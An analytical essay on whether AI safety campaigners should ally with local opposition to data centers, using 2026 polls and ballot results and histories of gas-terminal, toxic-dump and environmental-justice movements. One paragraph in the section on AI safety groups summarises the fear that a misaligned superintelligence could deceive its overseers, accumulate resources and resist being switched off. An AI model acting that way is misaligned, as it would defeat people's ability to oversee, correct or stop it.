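# Does Allying with Local Data Center Opposition Strengthen or Dilute Advocacy on Catastrophic AI Risk?

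## The two movements and what an alliance between them would mean

Data centers are warehouse-sized buildings full of computers. AI companies use them for training (making a model through large-scale computation) and inference (running the finished model for users). In the United States, they have become one of the most contested projects a company can try to build. Residents crowd planning meetings, collect signatures and vote projects down, mostly for local reasons.

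A separate and much smaller set of campaigners objects to the AI models themselves because of catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of civilization through loss of human control, misuse or extreme concentration of power. AI safety groups, the organizations whose main public aim is to reduce that risk, include PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Since 2025, people in and around these groups have argued over whether to ally with the opponents of data centers. An alliance is attractive because data center opposition has drawn crowds and won victories, but critics of the idea fear it would shift the safety campaign's focus from extinction to electricity bills.

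### The opposition to data centers

Siting fights, or disputes over whether a facility may be built in a particular place, often become public at planning meetings. On September 23, 2025, the planning commission of Howell Township, Michigan, considered a zoning exemption for a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta. About three people normally attend its meetings, but hundreds came from a township of about 8,000, and the commission had to find a bigger room. More than a hundred residents spoke against the plan, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m., according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, a spring 2026 article on both movements. One organizer told a local paper that the crowd ranged from goths with nose rings to grandmothers with walkers. The township then adopted a six-month moratorium, a temporary legal ban on approving or building a type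 of facility, and the developer later dropped the project. Opponents of data centers usually object to their effects on water, power bills and rural character.

In the midterm elections on November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, tracked the results and found that the side favoring restrictions won 46, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. Morgan County, Illinois, backed restrictions with 88%, and Alhambra, a city of 80,000 outside Los Angeles, secured a ban with 83% in the early count. Most of these places presumably already had a dispute over data centers, so their results are a poor guide to how towns without a proposed data center would vote.

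National polls fill that gap. The most recent is Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, a survey of 1,045 likely voters on November 15–17, 2026. It found 57% opposed to a data center in their community, up from 52% in July, and 35% in favor. Opposition was higher in the exit polls. NBC and CBS each found 76% opposed, as Lundry reports, and CBS found majorities among Democrats (87%), independents (78%) and Republicans (62%). In October, POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found only half opposed to a data center within three miles of home. These levels are hard to compare because the pollsters name different distances and sample different people, but opposition has risen where they have repeated a question. POLITICO's figure rose from 28% in January to half in October, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a university research center, measured a rise from 49%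 in March to 61% in a survey that ended in July.

How much people care is less certain. Gallup reported in May that 48% of Americans strongly opposed AI data centers in their area (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Yet an advisory firm cited by Fortune (2026) estimates that only 8% of opponents live near a data center, and the Pew Research Center found that many people were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them (Kennedy 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). In an October survey that OpenAI paid for, which Lundry describes, 3% of registered voters named data centers as the most important issue in their vote. The survey also included an experiment on question wording. When interviewers asked half the sample how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, 57% answered "a lot" or "some". When they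 first asked the other half whether those positions had any influence at all, only 33% reported any. People dislike data centers and will vote against one when it is on the ballot, but few choose a member of Congress based on the issue.

Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, has tried to combine local campaigns into a national one. In 2025 it wrote to Congress asking for a national moratorium, with the support of more than 230 organizations. In June 2026 it launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition. More than 500 organizations, with members in every state, now support the call for a moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026). The coalition's coordinating committee includes the Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana, the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network and Our Revolution, a left-wing political organization.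 The counts are the organizers' own, and signing a call takes an organization little effort, but several of these groups have won local disputes, and New York's governor has since approved a one-year statewide moratorium.

The coalition's slogan, "No New Data Centers", goes further than the opposition in Howell Township. Campaigners and scholars distinguish between NIMBY ("not in my backyard"), an objection to a facility in one's own area, and NIABY ("not in anyone's backyard"), an objection to it anywhere. The coalition has committed itself to the NIABY position, although a resident at a zoning hearing needs only a NIMBY objection.

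### The AI safety groups

The case for fearing catastrophe starts from how companies make AI systems. Engineers train a model rather than write its behavior line by line, and afterwards nobody can fully tell what it will pursue in situations unlike its training. The companies are racing toward superintelligence, a system better than people at almost every mental task. Those who fear catastrophe argue that a system like this, if its aims conflicted with human ones, could deceive its overseers, gather money and computing power, and resist attempts to switch it off, and that people might not get a second chance. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky state the conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Misuse is another worry, since a model that can find flaws in software or design a drug could also help someone attack a power grid or build a pathogen. Geoffrey Hinton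 and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, have similar concerns.

Such fears reached a wider public in September 2026. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners gathered at Downing Street after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic warned of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) says the warning was about extinction by the end of the decade, which would be far sooner. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has put her studies at the University of Leicester on hold because she thinks extinction could come within two years. A zoning case matters to someone who expects extinction that soon only if it changes what the AI companies do next.

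The groups' demands therefore concern what companies may train. PauseAI UK wants an international treaty that would temporarily stop the training of the most advanced models, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS's report on the group's November march. Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco campaign, asks the chief executive of every major AI company to commit publicly to a pause if all the others credibly do the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admired how precise that demand was and would have stayed away from a march whose message was simply that AI is bad. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that the group's request is easier to meet than those of climate campaigners because nobody has to stop using energy.

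For most of their history, the people behind these demands avoided the public and worked inside AI companies, government offices and think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game". It produced President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and requirements in the European Union's AI Act that companies test their models and disclose information about them. Persuading officials in private looked less promising after President Trump rescinded the order, the EU moved to delay parts of its Act, and investors and AI executives put more than $100 million into a network of political committees to support industry-friendly candidates.

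Even after turning to protest, the AI safety movement still aimed partly at persuading people inside AI companies. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, hoping to move the company's staff and leaders. He then organized the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco on March 21, 2026. The organizers chose a demand that Anthropic employees might support, and Trazzi told Understanding AI that the aim had not been to draw the largest possible crowd. About 200 people still came, making it the largest AI safety protest in American history at that point; earlier ones had drawn about 25. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives a looser estimate, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. By either estimate, a single township meeting in Michigan had drawn at least as many people.

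Growth has been faster in Britain. Only Miller and one other person attended PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023. On February 28, 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026), which organized the march with the left-leaning group Pull the Plug and others. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September, after the extinction warning and news of AI agents hacking companies. About 1,000 people then joined the group's march on November 21.

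The American figures show nothing comparable. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported that about two dozen people attended a Stop the AI Race rally in the city on September 17. About two dozen also rallied outside OpenAI's office there on October 20, as part of a walkout in 50 cities and college campuses called by a new group, Irreplaceable. Both events fell on working days, which probably kept the numbers down. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has offered another explanation, that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

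### Where the aims meet and where they part

Training the most capable models takes many data centers, so people who want slower AI development and people who want fewer data centers can both support slowing construction. They also share an opponent. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First described the danger to Transformer as unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power in their companies. That language would fit in at most data center protests. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covers the October rally outside OpenAI, where a speaker from Stop the AI Race addressed people whose signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Lundry finds a similar resentment in the election surveys. In the poll that OpenAI commissioned, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centers themselves.

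The two movements' aims begin to diverge over where data centers are built. A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, which Lundry cites, asked about data centers at three distances. Voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Judging by these results, many people would accept the same building somewhere else. The journalist Paresh Dave has also observed that factories making servers and electrical gear for data centers meet almost no resistance. Still, many people oppose building data centers anywhere, though fewer than oppose building them nearby. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) found that 51% think new data centers are bad for the country and 20% think they are good for it.

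The gap between objections to data centers and objections to AI models is wider. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed a data center within ten miles of home by 40% to 29%. Yet nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulation, and only 27% favored a pause. In the Annenberg surveys of the whole population, the growing anger was also about construction. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, while the share who think the government has done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. That share was already high, which leaves AI safety groups plenty of potential sympathizers.

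Either movement could therefore achieve its whole goal without achieving any of the other's. A treaty that paused training would still let companies build data centers to run the models they already have. If every American county banned new data centers, companies could still train models in the ones they own, or abroad.

The two sides also disagree about the technology. AI safety groups fear AI because they think it is improving fast, while some critics on the left see talk of extinction as advertising for the industry. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Senator Bernie Sanders's remarks about human survival had alienated some people on the labor left.

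### Four forms of alliance

An alliance can range from a single joint event to joint support for a bill, and the risks vary with the form it takes. Most of the alliances people have tried or proposed take one of four forms.

- **Speaking for each other's cause.** An AI safety group testifies at a zoning hearing about water and power bills, or a residents' group tells its members about loss of control. This asks the most of each partner's credibility, because each vouches for claims that it may not fully believe.
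- **One joint bill.** Both sides put their demands into one piece of legislation and lobby for it together. The existing model is the bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.
- **Separate campaigns with occasional cooperation.** Each side keeps its own name and demands, and they share a march or a letter when it suits both. London comes close to this. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched together in February. In November PauseAI UK held its own march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Two weeks later hundreds of people walked between the same two points behind Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion, as Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported, with demands about both AI and data centre growth.
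- **Support only at training sites.** AI safety groups join a siting fight only where a company plans to train its most capable models, and stay out of the rest. They never have to argue against data centers in general. They do have to know what a company will use a building for, and they offer nothing to most of the towns now fighting one.

People concerned with AI safety disagree about such an alliance. McCoy favors a broad one, and so does John Sherman, the president of the AI Risk Network, who wants the movement to reach out to people worried about data centers or their children. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, welcomed the mixture of groups at the February march, in a speech that opens Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The writer and researcher Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement at all, and Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist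 who now works in AI, opposes an alliance with broader anti-AI groups. Others attach conditions or are undecided. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says the group welcomes anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions, whatever their reason for concern. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who attended the march, thinks that groups with deep disagreements should be able to ally, but felt afterward that the other side had not cooperated. In its launch announcement, the Stop Data Centers Coalition based its case on bills, water, climate and corporate power, and took no position on catastrophic risk.

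### Capture, narrowing and durability

Whether an alliance strengthens or dilutes a cause depends on what happens to the cause's demands and to the people who make them. Three terms describe the possible outcomes.

Capture occurs when one partner in an alliance ends up pursuing the other's goals instead of its own. One can detect it by comparing what an organization asked for before the alliance with what it asks for, and spends its time on, afterwards. Leicht expects this to happen to a popular AI safety movement. Campaigners with outside money and a national agenda could also capture a residents' group, but AI safety groups are more likely to be captured because their side has fewer people.

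Narrowing happens when a general demand shrinks to the part that satisfies local objectors, and it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Suppose a coalition demands a halt to construction until Congress regulates AI, and legislators instead offer a rule that data centers must pay for their own power lines. The residents accept because their grievance was their bills, and the deal leaves out regulation of AI models. The AI safety group has not been captured, since it still wants everything it wanted before, but it has lost the allies who gave legislators a reason to respond to its demand.

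A movement is durable if both its organizations and its general demands outlast the dispute that started it. A residents' committee that wins its case and returns to ordinary zoning business does not qualify, and neither does a sweeping demand that no one organizes around anymore. Durability alone would not be enough for the AI safety groups, because a lasting movement against data centers could still be indifferent to what companies train inside them.

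## How often a siting fight grows beyond its site

An AI safety group that joins a siting fight hopes to do more than stop one building, so it matters how often these disputes spread beyond the original site. Famous cases are a bad guide because scholars have written at length about the civil rights movement and other struggles that spread, but very little about towns where a company proposed a power plant and nobody protested.

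Social scientists call this error "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. The sociologist Doug McAdam argues in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success* that it makes movements look more common than they are and hides what causes them. For example, if every famous movement followed a threat, threats will seem to cause movements unless someone also counts the threats that no movement followed. National movements also get far more attention than their numbers warrant. Of the protest events that McAdam and colleagues catalogued in Chicago between 1970 and 2000, only 6% had a national focus, and nearly three-quarters concerned the city or a neighborhood (McAdam and Boudet 2012, *From Not in My Backyard to Not in Anyone’s Backyard*).

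### Twenty communities at risk

McAdam and Hilary Boudet tried to avoid the error by starting from places instead of movements. Federal law requires an environmental review of energy projects that pose serious risks, so they used the published reviews to list communities where a company had proposed something hazardous, such as a nuclear plant or a terminal for liquefied natural gas. They picked 20 communities from 2000 to 2005. All 20 faced the kind of threat that supposedly provokes protest, whether or not anyone had protested. McAdam and Boudet then looked for letters, coordinated appearances, lawsuits and protests, as they describe in their book on the project, *Putting Social Movements in their Place*.

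Only one of the 20 communities produced what McAdam counts as a movement, and it was short-lived and tame. That community held 24 of the 28 protests, and none of the 28 involved an arrest, an injury or property damage. In almost a third of the communities, residents came to see the project as a source of jobs. Some places go further and organize in an industry's favor. *Frack Yes*, in Contexts, describes research by Colin Jerolmack and Edward Walker in a rural Pennsylvania community that welcomed fracking, where they found what they call "quiet mobilization" for the industry.

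The count depends on what qualifies as a movement. *To Act or Not to Act* (2012), by Rachel Wright and Boudet, covered the same number of communities with a looser threshold and found movements in 10 of 20. A town whose residents fill a hearing and write to the newspaper can meet that threshold while falling well short of the sustained protest McAdam has in mind. So about half the communities resisted in some organized way, and one kept up a protest campaign. Neither figure measures the rate of scale shift, the spread of a local dispute to a regional or national level. That rate must be lower than the rate of local resistance, since a dispute has to exist before it can spread.

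To find out why some communities resisted, Wright and Boudet used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome. Standard theories point to political opportunity (officials who might listen) and resources (money, skills and organizations). According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *What Makes People Mobilize*, both were present where communities mobilized, but they could not explain the mobilization alone. Residents were more likely to resist if the area had no industry of the same type or if they had fought a similar project before, because in both situations they were quicker to see the new project as a threat. Boudet's 2010 dissertation, *Contentious politics in liquefied natural gas facility siting*, adds that communities with plenty of resources mobilized whatever the level of threat or opportunity, while in the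 others both mattered. These patterns are tentative because twenty cases are few for separating so many conditions.

How people perceive a threat seems to matter more than its objective size. McAdam recounts an experiment in which William Gamson and two colleagues recruited 33 groups for a paid discussion of "community standards". The person in charge pressed them, with growing coercion, for statements that would help an oil company take away a man's gas station. By the end the participants could tell the company was using them, yet slightly fewer than half resisted. Although they had a grievance, they had no history together, and McAdam argues that people need a shared account of what is wrong and enough common identity to act on it. He says this is why movements usually start inside existing groups, as the Montgomery bus boycott did in Black churches. McAdam suspects that the standing of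 the person urging a group to act matters more than the message, but calls this informed speculation because almost nobody has studied it.

### Gas terminals on three coasts

Disputes over natural gas import terminals let researchers watch whether opponents in different places joined up, because many similar projects appeared within a few years. Ships carry natural gas as a very cold liquid, and an import terminal warms it back into gas. Before 2000 the US mainland had one working import terminal. By 2013 companies had proposed 59 and won approval for 26, according to *Social Barriers to Entry* (Srikant 2016).

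In *From NIMBY to NIABY*, Boudet (2011) found that siting disputes over liquefied natural gas (LNG) grew into regional campaigns on the Gulf and West Coasts but not in the Northeast. The strength of local opposition does not explain this pattern. While the disputes were under way, Oil & Gas Journal's *Public resistance narrowing LNG options in North America* reported that companies generally met less opposition on the Gulf than in New England or California. Boudet's comparison centers on four processes through which a dispute can spread.

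Frame bridging joins two descriptions of a problem that had appealed to different people. Several of the Gulf terminals would have used an "open-loop" system, which warms the gas with seawater and kills fish eggs and larvae in the water it takes in. Fishermen worried about smaller catches and environmentalists about damage to the ecosystem, so both could oppose the system without agreeing about natural gas. On the West Coast, a coalition called Ratepayers for Affordable Clean Energy combined household bills and renewable power in one argument, which was broader than the Gulf's because it applied to any terminal.

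A complaint that applies at more than one site can spread through relational diffusion, in which ideas pass between people who already know and trust one another. Fishing associations were such a network for the Gulf campaign. Salt Water Sportsman reported that after Louisiana's governor came out against open-loop terminals, a fishing group urged the governors of Alabama and every other Gulf state to do the same. One of the terminals still pending was planned for a site 11 miles south of Dauphin Island, Alabama, so Alabama anglers had the same reason to object.

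Existing networks did not always connect fishermen with environmentalists. On the Gulf, regional conservation groups and joint bodies such as the Gulf Fisheries Alliance did much of the brokerage, which means connecting groups that had little or no contact. Aaron Viles, in *In Case You Missed This News*, credited that alliance and Casi Callaway of Mobile Baykeeper, an Alabama environmental group, when a company withdrew its application for an open-loop terminal. But Viles was a campaigner celebrating a win, and the company's immediate reason for withdrawing was that Alabama's governor, Bob Riley, had signalled a veto.

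Riley's role is an example of certification, in which someone with recognized authority endorses a campaign's claims. Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, was the first governor to object. In a public letter, she opposed open-loop systems unless companies could prove that they would not harm the surrounding ecosystem, and noted that the governors of Mississippi and Alabama had followed her. These endorsements had legal force because a governor could veto a terminal in federal waters off the state's coast. In 2006 Blanco vetoed one such project, the Main Pass Energy Hub.

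In the Northeast, residents fought hard and sometimes won, as in Harpswell, Maine, where local opposition ended a proposed terminal. But their groups tended to form around one project or one body of water, judging by the names in McAdam and Boudet's book. These include the Anti-Broadwater Coalition, which opposed a terminal in Long Island Sound, the Save Passamaquoddy Bay 3-Nation Alliance, and the Coalition for Responsible Siting, whose name suggests it might have accepted a terminal elsewhere. The groups had no common target like the open-loop system, and no coalition linked their sites as the ratepayers' group did in California.

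Boudet also attributes the lack of coordination partly to regional circumstances. Dependence on imported gas was probably an obstacle in New England, which already received shipments through a terminal at Everett, near Boston. A campaigner there who said "not in anyone's backyard" would have had to explain where the region's gas should come from, while one who said only "not here" would not.

### What the gas industry did next

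Many of the import terminals would have failed without any protest. More than 50 had been proposed by 2010, but only five were running. Boudet's dissertation, which compares 13 proposals, concludes that local mobilization was enough to stop a project, but that projects could also fail without it. Meanwhile, fracking had made American gas cheap. In January 2012 the U.S. Energy Information Administration reported that most of the country's terminals had seen very little use in recent years. Two of them, Neptune and Northeast Gateway off Massachusetts, were not receiving regular deliveries.

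The industry then began building terminals to export gas instead. The United States is now the world's largest exporter of liquefied natural gas, and Sierra's *The Past, Present, and Contested Future of LNG Terminals* places the center of the boom in Cameron Parish, Louisiana. Three of McAdam and Boudet's 20 cases were there. The parish would give up nearly $15 billion in property tax between 2012 and 2040 if companies built every terminal they have proposed, according to Floodlight's *Trump-fueled gas boom has fenceline Gulf Coast communities on edge*.

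The Gulf campaign's success did little to prevent any of this because its main demand was about the use of seawater. The trade magazine Offshore reported that when Governor Blanco vetoed Main Pass, she still offered to support offshore terminals with closed-loop systems, which do not use seawater to warm the gas. Export terminals cool gas instead of warming it, so a rule about warming equipment does not apply to them. The campaign had spread across several states and brought in new participants, but its main demand was quite narrow.

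Fishermen and environmentalists did cooperate again. The Sierra Club (2022) reported that in 2022 shrimpers, oystermen and environmental advocates took 17 boats out at Lake Charles, Louisiana, outside a gas industry summit, to demand an end to the expansion of gas exports. Their demand was much broader than the one their predecessors had won, but the export industry was already established by then.

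### Data centers against this record

Opposition to data centers has already spread further than the campaigns against gas terminals, which became regional at most. Data center opponents have a national coalition and a statewide moratorium in New York.

McAdam's warning about selection still applies. A figure comparable to one in 20, or to 10 in 20, would require a list of every proposed data center, including those that towns ignored or welcomed. Most proposals may meet little resistance. But enough places have resisted to support a national campaign, which the fights over gas terminals never did.

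Some of the conditions that Wright and Boudet identified may explain the difference. Few towns had a large data center before the AI boom, so the industry is unfamiliar almost everywhere it goes. Companies are also proposing similar buildings in hundreds of places, which gives residents of Ohio and Illinois a shared complaint, as open-loop systems gave Gulf residents one. But if unfamiliarity is driving the resistance, it could weaken as data centers become familiar.

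Some of the growth came from outside the local fights. Food & Water Watch was already a national organization when it took up the issue. Neville and Weinthal (2016), in *Scaling up site disputes*, describe a similar case in Whitehorse, in Canada's Yukon, where residents protested against a plan for gas-fired generators. They argue that activists used the dispute to advance a broader campaign against fracking by linking the plant to distant gas extraction. This suggests that a general cause can enter a local dispute from outside, which is encouraging for AI safety groups. But the generators in Whitehorse would have burned the gas that the wider campaign wanted to leave in the ground. The link from a data center to human extinction has more steps, and residents would have to accept each of them.

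Frame bridging is the easiest of the four processes to see in the data center campaigns. The national coalition joined bills, water, climate and corporate power in one demand. An AI safety group could add another connection, since both movements already resent unaccountable companies. This is a more promising bridge than one between extinction and water use, which have little in common except the data center. It would still leave out people who object to a data center nearby but want AI development to continue.

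Relational diffusion probably happens through organizations such as the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, which had members and contacts before the data centers arrived. AI safety groups can contribute least here because they have few American supporters, and a volunteer from San Francisco has no local ties in Howell Township. If McAdam is right that the messenger's standing matters most, a township trustee who worries about AI would help these groups more than a visiting speaker.

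Food & Water Watch already puts towns in touch with each other, so an AI safety group would duplicate its work by trying to connect residents of different states. The safety group could instead introduce residents to people whom environmental organizers rarely know, including AI researchers, company employees and the officials who write AI policy. Safety campaigners made these contacts during years of private persuasion. How useful the contacts are to a town depends on whether its residents want to discuss AI or only the data center's effect on their wells.

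New York's governor, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have provided certification. AI safety groups could bring scientists as prominent as Hinton and Bengio, and a local campaign could not easily find anyone better known. But Blanco certified a claim that fishermen were already making, whereas a computer scientist who warns about loss of control lends no authority to a claim about groundwater. A planning commission may also have no legal power to consider anything else the scientist says. Such testimony would fit best where a company plans to train its most capable models in the proposed building, because the scientist could then speak about the project itself.

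## How protest against toxic dumps and nuclear plants became national movements

The campaigns against gas terminals never grew beyond their regions. In the 1970s and 1980s, campaigns against toxic dumps in the United States and nuclear reactors in West Germany and New England grew into national movements. Residents who had set out to defend one place ended up making national demands. These cases are famous because they spread, so they cannot show how often local campaigns do. But they help explain how a local complaint becomes a general demand, and why some of the resulting movements lasted while one fell apart within a few years.

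### Love Canal and the network that followed

From 1942 to 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped about 21,000 tons of toxic chemicals into an abandoned canal near Niagara Falls, New York. According to Kleiman's *Love Canal*, the company then capped the dump with clay and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar, hoping to shed its responsibility. Builders put up a school and about 800 homes for working-class families on and beside the site. After heavy rains in 1976, chemicals seeped into yards, basements and the school grounds.

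Love Canal residents organized for two years before the national media picked up the story in August 1978. Lois Gibbs, a housewife with no previous interest in politics, led the homeowners' association through a three-year campaign. The campaign won the relocation of 833 households, according to *Love Canal*, a history by CHEJ, the organization Gibbs later founded.

Until then, protests against hazardous waste had been scattered, and each group had to work out for itself how to fight, according to Brook's review (1994) of *EcoPopulism*, the sociologist Andrew Szasz's history of the movement. Once the Love Canal residents began to win, hundreds of people from around the country telephoned to ask how they had organized, according to EBSCO's *Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste Is Founded*. The Goldman Environmental Prize's *Lois Gibbs* also reports more than 3,000 letters. Gibbs responded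 in 1981 by founding the Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Wastes, which has since given information, training and technical help to thousands of community groups. The callers already knew they had a problem. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 1980 that the country had 19,000 hazardous waste sites.

The clearinghouse widened its demands in stages. In 1986 it warned members about factory smoke, infectious hospital waste and toxins stored at military bases. Two years later it first mentioned global issues in its literature, and in 1989 it resolved to take on all environmental hazards. Szasz describes this as a move from "not in my backyard" to "not in anyone's backyard", along with growing criticism of corporate power. Most of the new demands concerned things that could also make a member's family ill, so someone who had joined because of a dump could accept them without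 taking up an unfamiliar cause.

The movement also had laws to work with. Congress had passed a hazardous waste law in 1976 without any public pressure, but officials made little use of it until Love Canal. President Carter then signed Superfund, a law that makes polluters pay to clean up old dumps, a month before he left office. According to Szasz, hazardous waste rules were the only environmental regulations that became stricter under President Reagan, though they were weakened at first. The toxics movement was durable in that Superfund is still in force and Gibbs's organization still exists as the Center for Health, Environment and Justice.

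### Warren County and environmental justice

In 1978 someone illegally dumped polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which are toxic industrial chemicals, along 240 miles of North Carolina roads. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil in Afton, a mostly Black community in Warren County, although the site did not meet federal guidelines, according to The Exchange Project's *Warren County*. Residents spent four years challenging the decision in court and disputing the science behind it. When that failed, a broader coalition tried to stop the trucks carrying the soil in 1982. According to the UNC Libraries, there were seven weeks of protest and more than 500 arrests, but the state still dumped over 7,000 truckloads of soil.

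Despite this defeat, people often call Warren County the birthplace of the environmental justice movement, which campaigns against placing pollution in poor and minority communities. According to Environmental Health News' *Pollution, Poverty, and People of Color*, civil rights figures and religious leaders had joined the residents, and they argued that the state chose the county because officials put waste where Black people live. Gibbs's network had grown by taking on more kinds of hazards, while the Warren County protesters reached other towns with a claim about fairness that anyone living near a dump in a minority neighborhood could check against their own experience.

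The churches had the national reach to investigate that claim. In 1987 the United Church of Christ published a study that found 60% of Black and Hispanic Americans lived in areas with at least one uncontrolled toxic waste site, a figure the Christian Science Monitor's *'Green' Is Not White* repeated. That figure means little without the equivalent for white Americans. The study's more influential finding was that race predicted the location of commercial waste facilities better than income did. Scholars still disagreed about whether companies and officials had chosen places because residents were poor or because of their race, a debate Szasz stayed out of.

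In October 1991, 650 leaders from more than 300 community groups met in Washington for the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit. Hazel Johnson, who ran an environmental group in Chicago public housing, said in AlterNet's *Greens Get Real* (2000) that groups in different parts of the country began coordinating after the summit. In 1994 President Clinton signed an executive order telling federal agencies to address the disproportionate harm their programs did to minority and low-income communities. An executive order is easier to undo than a statute, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025, but the movement's organizations and demands have outlasted it.

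Warren County is an encouraging precedent for AI safety groups considering joining a siting fight, because the national campaigners' general cause grew even though they failed to stop the landfill. But the people of Afton were already living with the injustice that the civil rights campaigners wanted to end, whereas a family beside a data center has no comparable experience of losing control of AI. The defeat also left residents with the landfill, and more than twenty years later they were still pressing the state to keep its promise to decontaminate it.

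### The letters of 1990

In 1990, environmental justice groups sent angry letters to the large environmental organizations, which might have seemed natural allies for these communities. The New Orleans-based Gulf Coast Tenant Leadership Development Project and other groups condemned the environmental movement's "whiteness", the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists* reported that April. Three of the National Audubon Society's 315 staff members were Black at the time, according to National Geographic's *The Activists Fighting Against the Exclusionary History of the Environmental Movement*.

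The Southwest Organizing Project (1990), based in Albuquerque, wrote on March 16 to ten national groups, including the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation. About 100 people signed the letter, among them Penny Newman of Gibbs's clearinghouse and Benjamin Chavis of the United Church of Christ commission that had published the 1987 study.

The signatories objected that the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a national monument in New Mexico that included 13,000 acres the Pueblo of Acoma considered ancestral land, and that the Nature Conservancy and Audubon had opposed sheep grazing by a Chicano development project in one of the country's poorest areas. Several groups also took money from companies such as Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management, and the signatories thought organizations accountable to polluters could not represent the people living with the pollution.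 They told the ten groups to stop operating in communities of color within 60 days and not return until people from those communities made up 35 to 40% of the groups' staff.

A later essay, High Country News' *Letter of intent*, argues that the signatories were inviting environmentalists into a broader struggle for economic and social justice, rather than asking for jobs and a place in the environmental movement. The two sides therefore disagreed about who should join whom. The large groups responded mainly by slowly changing whom they hired. An official at the National Parks Conservation Association told High Country News that its staff diversity in Washington rose by 8 or 9% in 2004–05, without equal progress in the regional offices.

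Environmental justice groups meanwhile kept building their own organizations, and their movement became national largely without the big environmental groups' help. Three weeks after the Albuquerque letter, its senders held a regional meeting of activists of color, according to the Southwest Network for Environmental & Economic Justice. The national summit followed the next year.

AI safety groups would be open to some of the same complaints. Many of their people have worked at AI companies, and few live in the towns where data centers are planned. A safety group that claimed to speak for those towns, or arrived with a finished list of demands, would repeat what the signatories objected to.

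### Whether blocking dumps reduced waste

Szasz argues that the toxics movement had a larger effect than its local victories, because it pushed industry to produce less hazardous waste. In his account, public anger led to stricter national rules, which made legal disposal more expensive. Local residents also made it almost impossible to open new disposal sites, which made the remaining space scarcer. Companies therefore had a reason to generate less waste, and they described the change as voluntary.

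There is good evidence that local opposition blocked new hazardous waste facilities. In 1980 the EPA estimated that the country would soon need 50 to 125 of them. Public Utilities Fortnightly later counted only one landfill opened on a new site since the 1976 federal hazardous waste law, in Last Chance, Colorado, although disposal companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to open landfills and incinerators.

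It is harder to show that blocking sites reduced waste. Stricter rules would have raised the cost of disposal even if every town had welcomed a landfill. Superfund can also make a company pay to clean up a dump long after the company sent its waste there, which gives companies a reason to produce less waste whatever landfill space costs. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare places where disposal space ran short with places where it did not. The lawyer Michael Gerrard, in *Fear and Loathing in the Siting of Hazardous and Radioactive Waste Facilities*, argues that the shortage was much milder and more localized than usually claimed. If he is right, the rules probably did more to reduce waste than blocking sites did.

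Gerrard also identifies a downside, which is that old, substandard landfills stayed open and kept leaking because nothing replaced them. Resources for the Future's *Protest, Property Rights, and Hazardous Waste* raises the related objection that blocking a facility does not make the waste disappear. Szasz concedes that officials had not carried out the rules well enough to protect public health.

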